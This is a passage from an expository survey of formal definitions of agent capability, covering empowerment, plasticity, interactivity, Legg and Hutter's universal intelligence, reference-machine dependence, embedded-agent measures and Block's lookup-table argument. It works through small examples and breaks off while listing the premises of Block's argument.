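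If the inputs are coin tosses, the parity machine has n bits of plasticity over n steps, because each toss determines whether its output changes. The parity machine with exchanged outputs and the echo machine also have n bits. The three-step machine has 3 bits however long the interaction lasts. The zero machine has none, and neither does a machine that ignores its inputs and tosses a coin. Plasticity therefore distinguishes machines that react to their inputs from those that don't, and it stops increasing when the three-step machine stops reacting, but it doesn't depend on what the reactions are. With binary outputs, the maximum is n bits, so the echo machine reaches the maximum even though it has no memory.

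Unfortunately, the definition also gives every system zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. If the environment can only send 1s, the parity machine's outputs alternate between 1 and 0, but its observations carry no information because they could not have been different. Abel and colleagues accept this and suggest a variant based on an agent's limited memory, since an agent that forgets can find even a deterministic environment uncertain. The choice of environments can also produce odd-looking results. The parity machine reacts differently to endless 0s and endless 1s, yet it has zero plasticity over a set containing just those two environments, because the definition considers one environment at a time. Adding a third environment that tosses a coin once and then sends either endless 0s or endless 1s raises its plasticity to 1 bit.

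Agents and environments have the same mathematical form, so empowerment and plasticity can each describe either side. One side's empowerment equals the other side's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity. Empowerment here means the actual influence of one fixed policy, and no agent has any in an environment whose behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

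Abel and colleagues also prove that empowerment and plasticity limit each other. The information that flows from actions to observations and the information that flows from observations to actions add up to the mutual information between the two sequences. Two sequences of n binary symbols can share at most n bits, so an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same n steps add up to at most n. (The published formula counts the steps from a to b as b − a, which is one too few, but this doesn't affect the argument.) If a system tosses coins and its environment echoes the results, the system has n bits of empowerment and no plasticity. When the environment tosses the coins, the parity machine has n bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

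The paper illustrates this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn something new at every step but controls nothing. In the room at the far right, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can learn from the light only what it has just done. The rooms in between allow some learning and some control. The conflict applies to one pair of time intervals, so a mouse could spend an hour learning on the left and the next hour controlling the light on the right. A richer set of signals also raises the limit. The theorem therefore restricts what a system can do at one time through one narrow interface, but places no such limit on its whole lifetime.

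### Interactivity

Empowerment and plasticity require probabilities for what could have happened. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that needs only the single sequence of events that happened. The paper studies continual learning, in which a system has to keep learning because its world is too big to learn once and for all. Researchers usually create this condition by limiting the system's memory or computing time. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the system inside its environment, so it is always smaller than the environment.

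Their environment is a endless collection of cells, each containing one of a finite set of symbols. Two conditions apply:

- The environment must be able to carry out any computation.
- Every cell must follow the same local rule, so that its next symbol depends only on a few cells nearby.

John Conway's Game of Life satisfies both. Its cells are black or white, and each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Other researchers have built a universal Turing machine out of these cells.

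An agent in this environment is an automaton made of cells. Some cells contain its internal state θ, others its input x and others its output y. At each step, the output and the new internal state depend on x and θ. If the input cells completely enclose the internal state, nothing outside can affect the automaton except through its inputs. This gives the boundary between system and environment a definite location. The automaton occupies finitely many cells, so it has the limits of any finite-state machine.

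Let bₜ = (xₜ, yₜ) be the input and output at time t. Lewandowski and colleagues call a sequence of these pairs the agent's behaviour. Since it covers only one run, "record" is the better word here. With K for algorithmic complexity, the *interactivity* of the agent over the next T steps is

I_T = K(bₜ … bₜ₊ₜ₋₁ written from nothing) − K(the same record, given b₀ … bₜ₋₁).

Here the record runs for T steps from time t. In the second term, the program receives the past record as input, and this input does not count towards the program's length. Interactivity is therefore the number of bits by which knowing the past shortens the program. It is high only when the future is complex on its own but simple given the past.

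The main theorem states that the highest interactivity an automaton can reach lies between αC and C, up to constants, where α is some fraction below 1 and C is the automaton's capacity, which is limited by the number of cells in its internal state. For the upper limit, Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a description of the automaton is enough to reproduce its behaviour, so the record of that behaviour can't be more complex than the automaton's capacity. For the lower limit, they sketch an automaton that uses some of its cells to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller automaton. It searches all possible futures of length T and picks the output that leads to the most interactivity.

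The argument for the upper limit wrongly assumes that the automaton generates its whole record, which also includes inputs. Suppose a neighbouring automaton sends the zero machine 1,000 random bits, then repeats them. The second half of the record has a complexity of about 1,000 bits on its own and close to none given the first half. The zero machine thus gets an interactivity of about 1,000 bits with practically no capacity. Leaving the inputs out of the record wouldn't help, because the echo machine would copy them into its outputs. The limit holds for an automaton that receives nothing from outside.

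### The recorder

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose that interactivity "measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour." They call this a thesis because it is speculative and philosophical. They argue that an agent with low interactivity has either a simple future, with few possible behaviours, or a complex and unpredictable one, in which its experience doesn't shape what it does.

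We can test the formula on a few machines by letting each run for 1,000 steps and calculating its interactivity over the next 1,000. One is a *recorder*, which receives coin tosses for the first 1,000 steps, stores them and outputs 0. After that, its inputs are all 0, and it plays back the stored bits in order, starting again whenever it reaches the end.

| Machine and inputs | Complexity of the future record | The same, given the past | Interactivity |
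|---|---|---|---|
| Zero machine, inputs all 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Coin-tossing machine, inputs all 0 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Printer of the binary digits of π, inputs all 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Parity machine, inputs coin tosses | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Recorder with room for 1,000 bits | about 1,000 | about 0 | about 1,000 |

The figures ignore small terms, such as the length of a short program or the roughly ten bits that specify the number 1,000. The formula gives the zero machine and the coin-tossing machine the low values that the thesis requires. The recorder gets its value because its future outputs are 1,000 coin tosses, whose complexity is almost certainly close to 1,000, and because a short program can print the future record from the past one by copying the earlier inputs into the outputs.

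A recorder with room for m random bits scores about m. Besides those bits, it needs only a counter and a simple control, so its score is close to the theoretical maximum for its size. It also gives a simpler proof of the theorem's lower limit than the automaton that searches through all futures. But the recorder learns no rule. It can only play back the bits it stores, and it would do the same with any other 1,000 bits.

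Suppose instead that a machine watches an unknown two-state machine process coin tosses, deduces its transition table and then imitates it perfectly on new tosses. The past record saves the eight bits needed to specify the table and one more for the current state. The learner therefore scores about nine bits for its discovery, compared with the 1,000 the recorder scores for its memory.

Defenders of the thesis could reply that storing information is a form of adaptation, because the recorder's later outputs depend on what it received. But the recorder doesn't adapt "continually", since it stores nothing new after step 1,000 and keeps its score forever. The reply doesn't apply at all to a music box that is built with 1,000 random bits on its cylinder and ignores its inputs. Its plasticity is zero, yet it also scores about 1,000 once it has played the tune through, because interactivity measures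 what the past and the future have in common, whether or not the past influenced the future.

The argument for the thesis also supports only the inference from low interactivity to low capability, and even that inference is doubtful. The parity machine scores close to zero on coin tosses because the tosses are unpredictable, not because its reactions are independent of its experience. A computer that could learn thousands of rules would also score close to zero in an environment that sent it only 0s, because a single record contains only the reactions that the environment prompted.

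Lewandowski and colleagues also speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with that level or less, including behaviours that earn the most reward. The recorder is a counterexample if "learn" means learn from inputs, because it sustains 1,000 bits of interactivity but never learns to report parity, which involves only a few bits.

The conjecture also fails if "capacity" means only that the agent's memory is large enough for a programmer to rewrite the recorder to do the other task. Automata that fit into m two-valued cells and receive no input have 2ᵐ possible starting patterns, so they can output at most 2ᵐ different strings of length m + 1, half of all the strings of that length. A short program can find the first missing string in numerical order by running every pattern for m + 1 steps. The string's complexity is therefore only about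 log₂ m plus a constant, and its interactivity can't be higher than its complexity. For a million cells, log₂ m is about 20. A recorder in the same million cells can sustain an interactivity of nearly a million, but no programmer can make an automaton of that size output the missing string, because even a short program may need a lot of memory to run. The conjecture could be restricted to behaviours that fit in the agent's memory, but it would then amount to little more than the claim that a programmer can write into a memory whatever fits there.

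### Static and dynamic prediction errors

No program can compute interactivity in general, because none can compute algorithmic complexity. The definition also allows unlimited time to find the shortest program. It therefore counts a long, random-looking sequence as predictable if the sequence was generated from a hidden 100-bit number, although no real observer could predict it.

Lewandowski and colleagues therefore replace the length of a program with the errors of a predictor that belongs to the agent. The predictor v estimates a weighted sum of all later records, in which each further step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1. Its error after each step is

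δ = bₜ₊₁ + γ v(bₜ₊₁) − v(bₜ),

the difference between the estimate it made and the better one it can make after seeing the next record. If γ is 0, this is simply the error in predicting the next record.

The stand-in for interactivity compares two copies of the predictor over the next T steps, a static copy that stops learning and a dynamic copy that continues. It equals the static copy's total squared error minus the dynamic copy's. The value is high when the agent's current predictor would predict the coming steps poorly but could easily learn to predict them along the way.

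For example, a simple predictor might store one number, predict that the next output will equal it, and move the number halfway towards each output it sees. Suppose the number is 1 and the machine outputs −1 ten times. The static copy is wrong by 2 each time, so its squared errors add up to 40. The dynamic copy is wrong by 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, so its squared errors add up to about 5.3, and the difference is about 34.7. If the machine goes on outputting −1, both copies soon predict it and the difference falls to zero. If the machine outputs 1 or −1 at random, learning doesn't help, and the difference is zero on average.

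The stand-in avoids the formula's fault. The formula's first term starts from nothing, so everything the agent has stored counts in its favour each time it is played back. In the stand-in, the static copy has already learned from the past. Once a predictor has memorised the recorder's loop, both copies predict it perfectly and the recorder scores zero. If the predictor is too simple to memorise the loop, further learning doesn't help it, and the recorder still scores about zero on average. The recorder can score well only while the predictor is still learning the loop, or if the predictor keeps forgetting it. The two measures therefore score the recorder differently, and the stand-in is closer to what the thesis describes.

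It has a different weakness, since the score depends on what the predictor can't do. For example, a machine could output 1 ten times, then −1 ten times, and repeat this forever. The one-number predictor has to start again after every switch. Over ten steps, the difference is positive from every starting point, between about 1.2 and 34.6. The machine needs only a clock that counts to 20, and it never learns anything. If the predictor also has a clock, with one stored number for each of the 20 positions, the score eventually falls to zero.

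Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that seeks to maximise the stand-in does worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is exactly zero. If its rule for choosing actions stops changing, they argue, the actions become predictable and the predictor could converge on them. But the machine with the clock shows that the predictor may not converge if it is too limited or has no access to the clock. A sustained score is evidence that the predictor keeps changing, but the predictor may be changing only because it forgets.

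### Deep linear and deep ReLU networks

Lewandowski and colleagues use the stand-in to compare neural networks. Their agent has no external environment and observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A network, which serves as the policy, turns the last action into the next one, and a linear predictor estimates the actions to come. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It plans the next ten actions with its current policy.
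2. It computes the errors of a static and a dynamic copy of the predictor on this plan.
3. It adjusts the policy slightly to increase the difference.
4. It takes one action and lets the real predictor learn from it.

The policy therefore scores higher when it increases the static copy's errors and reduces the dynamic copy's. Lewandowski and colleagues tried two kinds of deep (multi-layer) network. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds. In a deep ReLU network, each unit also replaces negative values with zero, which lets the network compute far more complicated functions. In both cases they rescaled the outputs to a fixed range. Otherwise an agent could raise its score just by producing larger numbers, since doubling every output quadruples the squared errors.

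The deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, but the deep ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed. The linear networks' actions followed a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow for a short time but had to keep relearning. The ReLU networks' actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear networks increased their interactivity slightly. Adding layers increased it a lot but also made it oscillate more.

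This result is surprising if the score measures general capability, because several linear layers can compute only what a single one can. The extra layers do change how the network learns. The set-up may also favour linear policies, since the predictor that has to follow them is linear too. Lewandowski and colleagues chose a linear predictor because it is more stable, and they report no comparison with a nonlinear one. They suggest that unstable training may explain part of the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. Their networks had at most four layers, but each policy adjustment has to trace its effects back through ten planned actions, as if the network had 40 layers, and training can become unstable at such depths.

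The experiment therefore compares how well two kinds of network keep changing in a way that one linear predictor can learn. The agent responds only to its own output, so the results don't show how it would react to an environment. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using interactivity as an additional reward in ordinary environments, where the agent would also have to learn a model of its surroundings to estimate its interactivity.

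## Universal intelligence adds goals and weights

Empowerment, plasticity and interactivity need no goals, and each can give a high value to a machine that is no use to its owner. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from goals instead. They compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

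Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of a system with policy π. The sum runs over environments μ, where V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in μ and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ.

### Rewards, environments and weights

The system receives a reward, a number between 0 and 1, with each observation. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement because a tester can't explain a task in words to a dog or to most machines, but she can reward them for doing it. But a system may get a low total either because it couldn't do the task or because it never found out what the task was.

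In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the system guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head is right half the time. If they are biased, another guess may be better, but the system can learn this only from the results.

The coin game has no last round, so the total reward can grow without limit. If the tester compares totals after a fixed number of rounds, the ranking can depend on the number chosen. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds their totals are 90 and 36, but the second agent catches up after 640 rounds and leads from then on. The tester could instead make each reward count for 5% less with every round of delay. A reward 100 rounds away would then count for less than 1% of its value,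 and the system would have little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that doesn't require choosing a discount rate, so they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then determines the relative importance of early and late reactions. One might offer up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, while another offers nothing until round one million. A copy of the parity machine that goes wrong only at the millionth symbol can therefore lose some of its score, but not much. If the rewards halve every round, the mistake reduces the total by 2^(−1,000,000). If an environment offers a reward only in round one million, the mistake can lose all of it, but the environment's program has to specify that number. Written out in full, the number takes about 20 bits, which would divide the environment's weight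 by about a million.

Critics object that the real world doesn't cap anyone's rewards. Legg and Hutter reply that, strictly speaking, rewards aren't part of the world. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and gives the agent rewards, and the cap would apply to that system. They don't let the agent control its own rewards, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum.

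The sum includes every environment of this kind whose probabilities a program can compute. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, measured on a fixed universal Turing machine called the *reference machine*. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight favours systems that expect simple patterns. The weights don't reflect difficulty, since a very complex environment may give the full reward whatever the system does.

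### Behaviour, outputs and learning from reward

The formula depends only on the system's policy, so adding a thousand redundant states to the parity machine would not change its score.

The score doesn't measure how many different outputs a system can give. A comparison of the zero machine, the coin machine and a *win-stay machine* shows this. The win-stay machine starts with 0, repeats its last output if that output was rewarded, and otherwise switches. Each of four environments gives a reward of 2^(−k) at step k if the output meets a condition.

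| Condition for a reward | Zero machine | Coin machine | Win-stay machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output is 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output differs from the previous one | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Output repeats the previous one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.458 |

The coin machine can produce any string of outputs in any of these environments, yet it does no better on average than the zero machine, which can produce only one. The win-stay machine can react in only one way to each history, and it scores higher than both.

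The tie occurs because the four environments form two pairs, and in each pair one environment rewards exactly what the other doesn't. A machine that ignores its rewards behaves identically in both environments, so its total over the pair is fixed. Legg and Joel Veness introduced symmetric weights for the full measure, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this choice natural because it gives the random policy a score of exactly 1/2.

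If every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, any system that ignores its rewards also scores 1/2. This applies to the parity machine, to a chess program that always plays to win, and even to a system that follows written instructions perfectly, because for every environment where obeying them raises its score, there is an equally weighted one where obeying them lowers it by the same amount. Symmetric weights therefore turn universal intelligence into a measure of how well a system learns from rewards.

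Legg and Hutter also rank learners above specialists, without assuming symmetric weights. They expect a very low score for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people modified it. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue, because it can exploit regularities in many environments.

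A program that also remembers earlier rounds should do better, and one that plans ahead should do better still. One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each round, while climbing earns nothing in that round but leads to a large reward in the next. An agent that climbs whenever it can earns over five times as much as one that always rests, but a program that looks only one round ahead will usually rest. Legg and Hutter argue informally for this ranking of programs and note that more complex agents are usually difficult to compare.

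### Three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities 1, 2 and 3 and weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns 1 in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. Agent B earns nothing in the simplest and 1 in each of the others.

| Agent | Rewards in the three environments | Score with complexities 1, 2, 3 | Score with complexities 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
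| B | 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Agent A scores higher although B succeeds in twice as many environments. If the list continued without end, with one environment at each level of complexity, B would only tie with A even if it succeeded in every environment except the simplest, because 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar objection to the full measure. It argues that environments with a complexity of 100 or less determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Each of these more complex environments does have little effect by itself, since its weight is less than 2^(−100). But the claim may be too strong for them as a group, because their number grows nearly as fast as their weights shrink as complexity rises. For example, suppose each program consists of a number written in a standard compact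 code (the Elias delta code), followed by that many freely chosen bits. Programs longer than 100 bits then have about 14% of the total weight.

### Changing the reference machine

The last column of the table shows a possible effect of changing the reference machine. As with any change of programming language, complexities shift by at most a constant number of bits, so the weights change by at most a constant factor. In the example, a shift of two bits, or a factor of four in the weights, is enough to reverse the ranking.

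Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every environment that fits its history, weights each according to its complexity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute it. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence only if its weights come from the same reference machine as the measure's.

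One way to construct bad weights is to start with any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and add an environment that behaves exactly like the original weighted mixture of environments as long as the agent follows this policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the added environment never gives any reward again. Suppose the added environment gets weight 1/2 and the original mixture keeps only 1/200. While the agent follows the policy, it can't tell the two apart from its observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the added environment. An AIXI with these weights therefore expects a reward of at most 1/101 from any departure, so it keeps doing nothing as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so.

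Leike and Hutter call such weights dogmatic. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, dogmatic weights could keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right. An AIXI built with one reference machine can therefore score close to the minimum when the measure's weights come from another. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if someone picks the right reference machine for the measure.

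Another machine gives every policy the same expected reward, provided that only the first m actions matter. Every program on this machine begins with m free bits. If the kth bit is 1, the machine reverses the agent's kth action before passing it on. Programs that differ only in these bits have the same length and so the same weight. Each action is therefore as likely to arrive reversed as unchanged, whichever policy the agent follows.

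Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as a different one in every environment. If two deterministic policies ever react differently to the same history, one environment can lead both to that history and then give a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's choice and 0 for the other. A second environment can reverse these rewards. A reference machine can therefore put either policy ahead by giving almost all the weight to the environment that favours it. Universal intelligence thus ranks systems that comparisons of behaviour alone left unranked, but every such ranking depends on the weights.

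Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents. They proposed using only simple machines and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents that cope with many environments. Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural and hope their results will help researchers find natural ones.

Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine be able to run each other's programs with only a short translator might not exclude every dogmatic machine, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine. With the dogmatic weights described above, the translator that runs the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic machine needs at most about eight bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the standard machine and the favoured policy, but a policy such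 as "do nothing" has a very short description. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how short a program each machine needs to simulate the others, but the calculation has no stable solution.

An evaluator can still get a well-defined score by fixing a reference machine and reporting it, just as she reports her choice of test questions. But in choosing the machine she also chooses which goals and environments matter most, and neither algorithmic complexity nor the agents' behaviour determines that choice.

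### Tests that approximate the measure

The exact score is also impossible to compute because no program can calculate algorithmic complexity for every environment. Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition rather than a test, but they outline how a test might work. An evaluator could generate random programs, run the system in the environments they describe, and combine the results. If she generates the programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a program of n bits appears with probability 2^(−n), so a plain average already includes the weights, and weighting the results again would count simplicity twice. She could also go through the programs from shortest to longest, but she would have to reset the system after each one so that it couldn't learn the order.

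Some short programs take an extremely long time to run. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, Kt, therefore adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 10-bit program that runs for about a million steps has a complexity of about 30. Unlike ordinary algorithmic complexity, Kt is computable.

José Hernández-Orallo used Kt to build the C-Test, which resembles the letter puzzles in human intelligence tests. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m, while "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" has complexity 14 and continues with d. He chose sequences with one explanation much simpler than the others, so the answers depend less on the choice of reference machine. People's results on the test were plausible. Legg and Hutter mainly criticize the test for being passive, because the answers don't affect what comes next.

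Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe addressed this in 2010 with their *anytime test*. The evaluator can stop it at any time, and running it longer gives a better estimate. The test moves to more complex environments when the system does well and to simpler ones when it does badly. It uses only environments where the system can keep influencing its rewards, and it balances the rewards so that acting at random earns zero on average. These conditions avoid spending time on environments that would give every system the same reward.

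Legg and Veness tested the sampling approach on actual programs. They generated random environments in a variant of BF, a programming language with very few commands, and averaged the rewards over runs of limited length. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first, followed by standard programs that learn from rewards, and the random agent came last. This was roughly the order they expected, so the estimate gives sensible results for simple agents. However, they used only one reference machine, so the objection that another machine could reverse the order still stands.

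### An agent inside its environment

All these versions place the system outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can damage it, read its memory or slow its calculations. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) point out that a real agent designed to maximise Legg's measure would compute forever and never act. They change the measure in several steps.

They first limit the agent's memory and the number of computing steps it can take per action. If it fails to choose in time, a default action takes effect. The agent may also rewrite its own program, so at each step it outputs an action and a new policy. This version combines Legg's measure with bounded optimality, Stuart Russell's idea of judging a program by how well it can do on a given computer.

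Next, they store the agent's program and memory in the environment. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines the actual one. Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary, because the environment can write any information directly into the agent's memory. The environment can also recognise a particular program, so for every agent there is an environment that gives that agent no reward and every other agent the maximum reward.

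In the final version, the environment also runs the agent's program and determines how much computing it can do, so no separate time limit is needed. A designer chooses only the starting program, up to a maximum length. The program's value is the expected total usefulness of everything that follows, calculated using the probabilities in the designer's model of the world. One example uses a grid of cells like the one in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a patch of cells containing a pattern called a "heart", and its score is the number of steps the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting patch may need to detect and avoid them.

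The final version no longer depends only on the policy. If an environment erases every program longer than 100 bits, a program under that limit and one over it get different scores, even if they would behave identically when left alone. Orseau and Ring also note that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear as soon as they interact, after which "the agent" is the part of the world that the scoring rule is applied to. Their measure describes what a designer can achieve by starting a particular program in a particular world. This is closer to an engineer's problem than universal intelligence is, but further from a definition of capability by behaviour.

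### Capability and the ability to acquire it

Some researchers object to equating intelligence with success. François Chollet defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account a system's built-in knowledge and experience. The computer scientist Pei Wang defined it in 1995 as the ability to adapt to an environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang's definition concerns how a system's capability changes over time rather than its level at any one moment.

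Two environments each run for 1,000 rounds and give a reward of 1/1,000 for every correct answer. The correct answer is the parity of the symbols so far in one environment and the opposite parity in the other. A fixed machine always reports parity. A switching machine has both rules built in, starts with parity and changes to the other rule after a wrong answer. A learning machine starts with neither rule, guesses for ten rounds and then uses the correct one.

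| Machine | Reward when parity is correct | Reward when the opposite is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switching | 1 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Learning | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

With equal weights, universal intelligence ranks the switching machine first and the fixed machine last. Learning therefore raises a system's score, and Legg and Hutter note that the measure also tests how quickly a system learns. But the score doesn't depend on where the system's knowledge came from. Chollet's definition could rank the learning machine above the switching machine, because the switching machine's designer supplied both rules. The fixed machine never adapts, so it shows no intelligence in Wang's sense even when all its answers are right.

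A system's behaviour includes its reactions to every possible history, so it contains the information needed to see its capability change. It doesn't show how much knowledge the designer built in. Besides behaviour, Wang's definition therefore needs a standard of success and a way to compare performance at different times, while Chollet's also needs information about how the system came to be what it is.

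Legg and Hutter reject limited resources as part of the definition of intelligence. They argue that if every real system has limited resources, mentioning the limits is unnecessary, and that if a new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent. They add that a rat that could learn as well as a human wouldn't be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. The rat example is a good objection to dividing capability by resources, but a weaker one to Wang's definition, which treats scarcity as the condition that makes adaptation necessary.

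Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, defines separate measures of learning and capability. Acquisition efficiency is the amount of useful information a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. A fully trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it can still do a lot. *Adaptive reach* measures this capability as the probability that the system achieves its goal or keeps itself in a viable state, averaged over a chosen distribution of environments.

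Djordjevic uses a small calculation to compare three agents that must choose the action matching a relevant bit while ignoring an irrelevant one. The first learns the rule, the second memorises the right action for all four combinations of the two bits, and the third stores only the irrelevant bit. Djordjevic then varies the number of irrelevant bits from one to four across 1,000 environments. An agent must reach a threshold of 0.8 to remain viable.

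| Agent | Accuracy in training | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memorises combinations | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Stores the irrelevant bit | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The first two agents have the same training score but very different reach. This difference depends on which environments are chosen. If every environment had only one irrelevant bit, as in training, the four memorised combinations would be enough, and both agents would have a reach of 1.

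### Choosing a distribution of tasks

Adaptive reach leaves the evaluator to choose the environments and goals, and Djordjevic argues that any behavioural definition requires such a choice. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the need for this choice its central point about artificial general intelligence. It defines a general system by conditions such as succeeding at most tasks, learning new ones and coping with small changes, all relative to a probability distribution over tasks. A system that succeeds at one task and fails at another can therefore count as general under a distribution that contains only the first task, but not under one that contains only the second.

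Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can destroy generality, but the proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose a system counts as general if it fails at no more than 5% of tasks, and it currently fails at none. Moving 6% of the probability onto a task it can't do would disqualify it, but moving 4% would not. The size of the change needed to disqualify a system therefore depends on how close it already is to the permitted failure rate.

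Part of Majumdar's case rests on "no free lunch" theorems, which state that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already replied to this objection that their weights aren't uniform. Unequal weights allow one agent to be better than another overall, but they are still a choice of distribution, so the dependence Majumdar describes remains.

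In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) asks which definition would be most useful for comparing people with AI systems. Chen judges six candidates, including reward maximisation and learning efficiency, by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's criteria that a good definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research and simple. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

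A system might predict its environment perfectly but be unable to do anything that affects its reward. Its predictions would then add nothing to its universal intelligence score in that environment, while Chen's definition at least lets an evaluator identify which of the two parts is missing. She could see the predictions in the system's behaviour only if the system output them or acted on them, and she would still need a standard for what counts as a benefit.

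The table below sets what each measure takes from a system's behaviour against what someone has to add.

| Measure | What it takes from behaviour | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Class of behaviours | The full map from inputs to outputs, for every machine of a kind | A choice of kind |
| Task score | Reactions to chosen inputs, up to a chosen stopping point | A standard of success |
| Empowerment | Nothing about how the system actually chooses its actions | The effects of possible actions on later observations, and a number of steps |
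| Plasticity | The influence of observations on actions | A set of environments |
| Interactivity | The record of a single run | A programming language and a number of future steps |
| Universal intelligence | Reactions in all computable environments with capped rewards | Rewards, and weights from a reference machine |
| Adaptive reach | The probability of success in each chosen environment | A goal or viability condition, and a distribution of environments |
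| Wang's adaptation | How reactions change with experience | A standard of success, and limits on knowledge and resources |
| Chollet's efficiency | Skills gained and experience used | A choice of tasks, and an estimate of built-in knowledge |
| Orseau and Ring's embedded measure | Only what follows from running the starting program in its world | A measure of usefulness, a model of the world and a limit on program length |

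## Can a lookup table have the same capability?

If capability depends only on behaviour, two systems that react identically to every history are equally capable, however differently they work inside. Philosophers have tested this consequence by imagining a machine that only looks up replies someone stored in advance.

The case began as an objection to the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy gave an early version of the objection in 1956 (quoted in Shieber, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, 2007). They remarked that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses to all possible inputs would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but wouldn't fit our usual concept of it. The philosopher Ned Block developed this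 into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

### Block's argument

Block first strengthens the view he wants to attack. Someone may be able to converse but not do so, because she is paralysed or prefers to seem stupid. He therefore restates the view so that it defines intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any verbal inputs. Intelligence here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

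He then imagines programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write what his fictional Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line. A more compact version is a tree, with a branch for everything the judge might type and one stored reply on each branch.

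The argument has four premises:

1. If intelligence were the capacity to converse sensibly, every system with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. A machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour is logically possible.
3. This machine has the capacity to converse sensibly.
4. This machine isn't intelligent.

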